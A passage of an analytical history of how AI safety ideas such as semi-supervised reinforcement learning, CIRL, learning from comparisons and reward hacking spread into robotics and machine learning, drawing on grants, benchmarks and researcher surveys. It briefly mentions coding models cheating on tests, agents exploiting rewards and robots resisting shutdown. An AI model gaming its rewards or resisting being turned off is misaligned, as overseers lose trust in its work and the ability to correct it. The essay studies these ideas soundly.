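Semi-supervised reinforcement learning went from a safety proposal to a machine-learning experiment within a year. Christiano described it on his blog in 2016, and that June "Concrete Problems" presented it as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem that it is impractical for people to judge everything an agent does. The agent sees its reward in only a small share of its attempts but has to do well in all of them. For example, a passenger might grade one in ten of a self-driving car's trips. The car could learn from the graded trips that hard braking scores badly, and use the ungraded ones to practise braking gently.

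Amodei and colleagues also suggested a first experiment. A researcher could take a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, show the agent its reward in a random 10% of attempts, and check whether it learns nearly as fast as with the full reward. This needs no human participants and only a few lines of new code to hide the reward.

In December 2016 Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel, Sergey Levine and two colleagues published "Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning". They adapted the problem to robots. In their version the reward is available in some settings, such as a laboratory where sensors track every object, but not in others, such as a home. Their method works as follows:

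1. The robot learns the task in the laboratory by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. The program treats the robot's own successful attempts as if an expert had demonstrated them.
3. In the settings without a reward, an IRL algorithm infers one that explains those attempts, and the robot practises to maximise it.

In simulated tasks, some of them controlled from images, this worked better than training a network to predict the reward directly.

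The shared name and the timing suggest that the idea came from the safety proposal. The two groups also had personal links, as Abbeel had supervised the doctorate of John Schulman, a co-author of "Concrete Problems". But Finn, Levine and Abbeel already had most of the tools, having published a deep IRL method earlier in 2016. They also had a reason to work on the problem apart from AI risk, since robots outside the laboratory lack a reward. The safety proposal probably gave them a name for the problem and a clear way to set it up.

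The paper mainly aimed to help robots generalise, not to help people supervise very capable systems, so it adopted the technique without much of its original purpose. The technique also didn't spread far under that name. Several of the same researchers returned to the problem in 2022 with "How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning", which found that simply giving unlabelled recordings a reward of zero often works well.

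### Grants

The Future of Life Institute made the first large round of grants for AI safety research in July 2015. It gave about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk, to 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applications. The average was about $190,000 per team, enough to pay a student or a junior researcher for a few years. One grant went to a proposal for a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of IRL, and the CIRL paper appeared a year later. The round also supported Evans's work on inferring the preferences of people who make predictable mistakes.

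Open Philanthropy gave larger sums to fewer places. In August 2016 it granted Berkeley about $5.6 million to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and in 2017 about $1.5 million for safety research by Levine and Dragan. The centre brought in people who might have worked on something else, including Lawrence Chan, who began the assistive bandit paper as an intern there.

The dates don't support the idea that these larger grants produced the main ideas. The CIRL paper was public two months before the centre's grant. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI came in March 2017, about three months before the paper on comparisons, by which time the project must have been well under way. Amin and Singh worked on ambiguous rewards with National Science Foundation funding. Funders also tend to choose people who are already doing the work they want, so a paper can follow a grant even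 if the grant changed little.

Across the whole field, money and scientific attention also rarely arrived together, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong. Interpretability received about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, whereas funding for governance outpaced publications. But a count of grants leaves out the salaries that companies pay many interpretability researchers, and it also leaves out much of the spending on RLHF, which researchers developed mostly inside companies. Philanthropic grants matter most for work that no company wants to pay for, such as the continued Berkeley research on missing features. The same analysis found that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023, long after the main reward-learning ideas had spread or failed to spread.

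### Shared mathematics and rewards that come with the task

Researchers borrow an idea more easily when it is already written in notation they use. The CIRL game can be reduced to a partially observable Markov decision process, which roboticists had used for years, and the work on missing features starts from the usual reward function, a weighted sum of features. Soares's problem of a machine whose understanding of the world no longer fits its programmers' concept of diamond had no equations that a machine-learning researcher could start from, and it stayed almost entirely within the safety community.

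The standard mathematics also made the central problem hard to see. Hadfield-Menell pointed out in the 2018 interview that the usual model of decision-making begins with an objective supplied from outside. He thought this was a reasonable way to make progress but had "put blinders on the field". Ideas can also spread without much mathematics; for example, most people probably learned about reward hacking from a story about a boat going in circles.

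Benchmarks built the same assumption into everyday work by treating the supplied score as the right goal. An Atari game comes with a score, and groups can compare their algorithms only if they all use it. If a researcher decided that the score was the wrong goal and replaced it, nobody could compare the result with other work.

If rewards supplied with a task kept people away from reward learning, interest should have been greatest where tasks had no score, and the history fits this fairly well. Robots in homes and factories have no built-in score, and roboticists were training robots from demonstrations long before 2015. Researchers working on games had scores and mostly ignored reward learning. Language-model developers had no formula for a good summary or a kind answer, so they trained reward models. When they turned to mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, much of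 their effort went back to handwritten rewards. Money and public attention also moved towards chatbots in these years, so for language models it is hard to separate their effect from that of lacking a score. The contrast between robotics and games, however, appeared before that shift.

Benchmarks with a known reward were useful for testing because researchers could hide the reward from an agent and then check the agent's behaviour against it. Reusable code makes a problem easier to work on, but it doesn't give people a reason to care about it. DeepMind's gridworlds were free and ran on an ordinary computer, yet most of the follow-up work on side effects came from safety researchers.

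Small experiments probably hurt CIRL in deep learning, where researchers expect a method to work on large problems. They mattered less in robotics, where a study with twelve participants is normal. The experiments were small because nobody had an algorithm for larger games, so the underlying obstacle was computation. AssistanceZero partly removed that obstacle in 2025. If small experiments had been the main problem, assistance games should now be spreading quickly among people who train language models, but so far only a few papers have tried them.

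### Products and the price of human judgements

The clearest difference between comparisons and CIRL is that comparisons met a commercial need. Companies had models that continued text and needed them to answer questions, and training on comparisons achieved this at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Reward hacking became a practical problem for the same companies when their coding models began to cheat on tests.

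Researchers who were not responding to commercial demand developed the method until it was cheap and reliable enough to sell. The 2017 team taught simulated robots to do backflips, five years before ChatGPT, and most people who worked on learning from preferences before them had no product in mind either.

Companies also had reason to avoid the rest of value learning. Hadfield-Menell warned in 2018 that systems can be "too corrigible for the market". His example was Clippy, the cartoon paperclip in Microsoft Word, which kept asking users whether they wanted help and went away whenever they said no. It was so annoying that it became a joke among computer scientists. A machine that is unsure of its goal and checks with the user would have to ask far better questions to avoid the same reception. This may partly explain why developers kept the learned reward and dropped the uncertainty, although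 the difficulty of training such a machine would have been enough to explain it.

People often cite the cost of human judgements as a reason reward learning spread slowly. In 2017 each judgement cost less than a cent, but judging long chatbot answers takes longer. If one comparison takes five minutes and a labeller earns $20 an hour, a million comparisons cost about $1.7 million. A large company can afford this, but most university groups can't, so the simpler method of 2023 appealed to them because it could use existing collections of comparisons. Having an AI model make the comparisons reduced the cost further.

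The cost of human data affected who could use RLHF more than whether anyone used it, and it was a bigger obstacle for CIRL. Researchers can reuse a set of comparisons for another model, but a person playing a cooperative game responds to what the machine does. Whenever the machine changes, researchers need either new sessions with people or a simulated person. If the simulation is poor, the machine's help can be worse than no help.

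### Forums, vocabulary and a fringe reputation

Safety researchers often published where other researchers didn't look. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports their reasons. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided machine-learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, and that they were too busy. Some also expected very capable AI within a few years and thought even three months was too long to wait for a conference.

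Forum publication can't explain the difference between the two NIPS papers, and it didn't always block uptake. Christiano's blog post led to a section of "Concrete Problems" and a conference paper within the year, and IRL researchers cited the blog post by Steinhardt and Evans. In both cases, the authors also wrote for machine-learning researchers and knew which parts would interest them. Arguments that stayed on forums had nobody to adapt them for that audience.

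Differences in vocabulary probably delayed some connections, but not for long. The Berkeley group that worked on feature mismatch cited the European work on "worldviews" within two years. New terms can also help ideas spread. "Reward hacking" gave people a short name for something they had seen in their experiments. "Alignment" spread even further, partly because people could use it for almost any improvement to a chatbot.

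The safety community's association with speculative risks was a more serious problem. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that presenting safety as a matter of preventing human extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and can create resistance among those who doubt predictions of extinction.

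Some critics objected to the theory itself. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) describes AI practitioners as either unaware of the alignment problem or indifferent to it. One reason it gives is that the literature confuses "strategic" catastrophes, which the paper calls unsafe, with "agnostic" ones, which it calls safe. A theory is of little use to engineers if it's unclear which systems it applies to. The paper defines the strategic kind and offers a proof that most machine-learning algorithms in use at the time didn't have the problem.

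The peer reviews of 2016 and 2017 suggest that reputation mattered less for papers with technical results. Most reviewers ignored the safety motive but didn't hold it against the papers. Reputation more likely reduced the number of people who read safety writing.

The sociological study *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines four practices that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, take career advice from the same circle, join an AI company, and keep reading research on the community's forums. On this account, the community trained its members well and placed them in companies,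 universities and policy organisations. RLHF likewise reached the industry more through safety researchers who worked there than through people outside the community who had read its arguments.

Few people in the community seem to have responded to the study. When someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the comments were about how hard it was to read, and one commenter struggled to find the main point. Krueger has made some of the same criticisms from inside the community. He wrote on LessWrong that unsupported claims on the forum lead some established academics to think its members are very confident and know very little. According to Transformer, language researchers also complain about newcomers who reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with academic venues.

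### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys offer a more direct test of whether researchers rejected the safety argument. AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed authors from leading conferences four times. Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that a very capable system will do what people literally request, even when they wanted something else, and answered questions about it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third.

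| | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they invited | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | Authors at five conferences and a journal |
| Respondents (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| The argument points at an important (2023: "very important") problem | 34% | 41% |
| It is among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 13% |
| It is harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
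| Society should give safety research more priority | 48% | 70% |

One answer is labelled differently in the two reports. If the questionnaire itself changed, the stronger wording should have led fewer people to choose that answer, so it can't explain why the combined share for the two highest answers rose from 39% to 54%. The 2023 survey drew respondents from more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinions in general.

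In the 2016 survey, only 30% of respondents thought the problem was unreal or unimportant, so most hadn't dismissed it. But 63% thought it was less valuable to work on than other problems in the field, and only 8% thought it was more valuable. In 2023 respondents still didn't generally consider it more valuable than other work. A researcher can accept Russell's argument and still work on image recognition because the problem seems distant or they can't see what to do about it. The rise in concern came mostly too late to explain the spread of reward learning, since chatbots trained on human preferences were already in wide use by the 2023 survey.

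Other answers from 2023 show how researchers could agree with the technical point but distrust the people making it. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which is close to reward hacking. But about 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

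For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server. They ran the survey in the summer of 2024 and used 4,260 responses. They asked a more open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered in their own words. About 4% gave answers that the team classed as alignment and control and 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The team criticises the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as forecasters and for coming from an organisation focused on existential risk.

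The two results are compatible, because someone who thinks alignment is a very important problem may still worry most about fake news. An open question measures what comes to mind first, while a question that follows a summary of an argument measures whether people find the argument convincing. What comes to mind first may matter more for uptake, because people choose research topics without hearing an argument beforehand.

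AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method on the grounds that the invitations didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey reached the end, and only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. It also argues that funders had little influence, because money for such surveys is easy to find and much of it goes to respondents. The first survey does fit Ahmed's description of a community whose practices support one another, since the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy helped fund it and its write-up credits Bostrom with inspiring it. These ties are a reason to examine the questions carefully, but they don't make the answers wrong.

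AI Impacts also says that O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. From 99,516 invitations, 7,595 people started the survey (7.6%), and the team used answers from 4,260 of them (4%). AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results when the *FAQ* came out.

Researchers may also not have known the ideas. Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers. The table shows how many respondents had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

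| Concept | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (the idea that very different goals lead to similar steps, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 70% |
| Empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in learning theory | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields, a statistical model | 41% | 44% |

The abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence doesn't fit these figures. If 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The figure for scalable oversight is the most relevant here, because "Concrete Problems" had presented scalable oversight to machine-learning researchers as a research topic nine years earlier. But many respondents were also unfamiliar with technical ideas from their own field, so their ignorance of safety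 terms may partly reflect how specialised the field has become.

In Field's survey, the people least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Field concludes that better explanations would help, but it could equally be that people who aren't worried don't read about safety. Field didn't ask about reward hacking or inverse reinforcement learning, so the survey doesn't show whether the ideas that spread are better known than those that didn't.

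### Comparing the causes

The next table sets six ideas against the causes that can be checked most easily.

| Idea | Authors from two fields | Easy to test on existing tasks | Solved a problem for products | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very wide |
| Reward hacking as a general problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very wide |
| Semi-supervised reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No | Quick but narrow |
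| CIRL | Yes | No | Not directly | Robotics and IRL |
| Inverse Reward Design | Yes | No | No | Narrow |
| Machines that outgrow their programmers' concepts | No | No | No | Hardly any |

Every idea that spread, including some that spread only a little, had authors from two fields. Ideas that were easier to test were taken up faster, and only ideas that solved a problem for products spread very widely. Six cases chosen in hindsight can't prove that these factors caused uptake, especially since the factors overlap. An idea that is easy to test, for example, is also easier to turn into a product.

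### Whether the fields needed the safety community

Perhaps none of this matters much, because engineers would have run into the same problems anyway. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Researchers knew about the circling bicycle and had the reward-shaping theorem by 1999, they were working on missing features by 2007, and a group outside OpenAI trained a summariser on human ratings in 2019.

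Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make this argument more broadly. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that the largest group concerned noisy data and unusual inputs. They see such work as a natural extension of older safety engineering, which made aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe without any theory of superintelligence. Their review categorizes both RLHF and imitation through IRL as ways to control AI systems, alongside other practical methods.

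The review can't show who influenced whom. Its search terms included every form of "robust", which must have brought in many papers on noise and outliers. It left out forum posts, where much of the early safety argument appeared. Two fields can also resemble each other without one having influenced the other. For example, the concern with control in aviation doesn't explain why a particular team decided in 2017 to train neural networks on human comparisons.

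The rival account explains the problems themselves better than it explains the general theories. Anyone who trains enough agents will see one exploit its reward, and anyone who builds enough robots will leave out a feature. But the bicycle researchers fixed the problem in their own task, and the 1999 theorem dealt with one kind of bonus, while safety researchers argued that these were cases of a single problem that would get worse as systems improved. The off-switch game also has no obvious counterpart in earlier robotics, because engineers hadn't had to repair robots that resisted being turned off.

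The safety community probably affected the timing of RLHF more than the final outcome. Once language models could write fluent text, companies had a strong reason to train them on human judgements, and the parts of the method were available. Without the OpenAI team, someone else would probably have combined those parts, perhaps a year or two later and with less interest in whether the reward model could be trusted.

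The final table gives the main outcome for each idea in each community. "Credited use" means papers cite the safety work they draw on, and "neglect" means few papers used the idea although it was relevant. Cells with two outcomes list the earlier one first.

| Idea | Robotics | IRL research | Mainstream machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rewards can be wrong | Independent discovery, then credited use at Berkeley | Independent discovery, then credited use | Independent discovery, then credited and increasingly uncredited use |
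| Machines should learn what people want | Independent discovery | Independent discovery, then credited use | Credited use in 2017, mostly uncredited use since |
| Human and robot as partners in a game | Credited and uncredited use | Credited use | Neglect, then a little credited use from 2025 |
| A robot that accepts an off switch because it is unsure | Mostly neglect | Mostly neglect | Neglect |
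| Feature mismatch | Credited use at Berkeley | Independent discovery | Mostly neglect |
| Wrong models of human behaviour | Credited use at Berkeley | Credited use | Mostly neglect |
| Semi-supervised reinforcement learning | Quick use under the same name | Neglect | Later work under other names |
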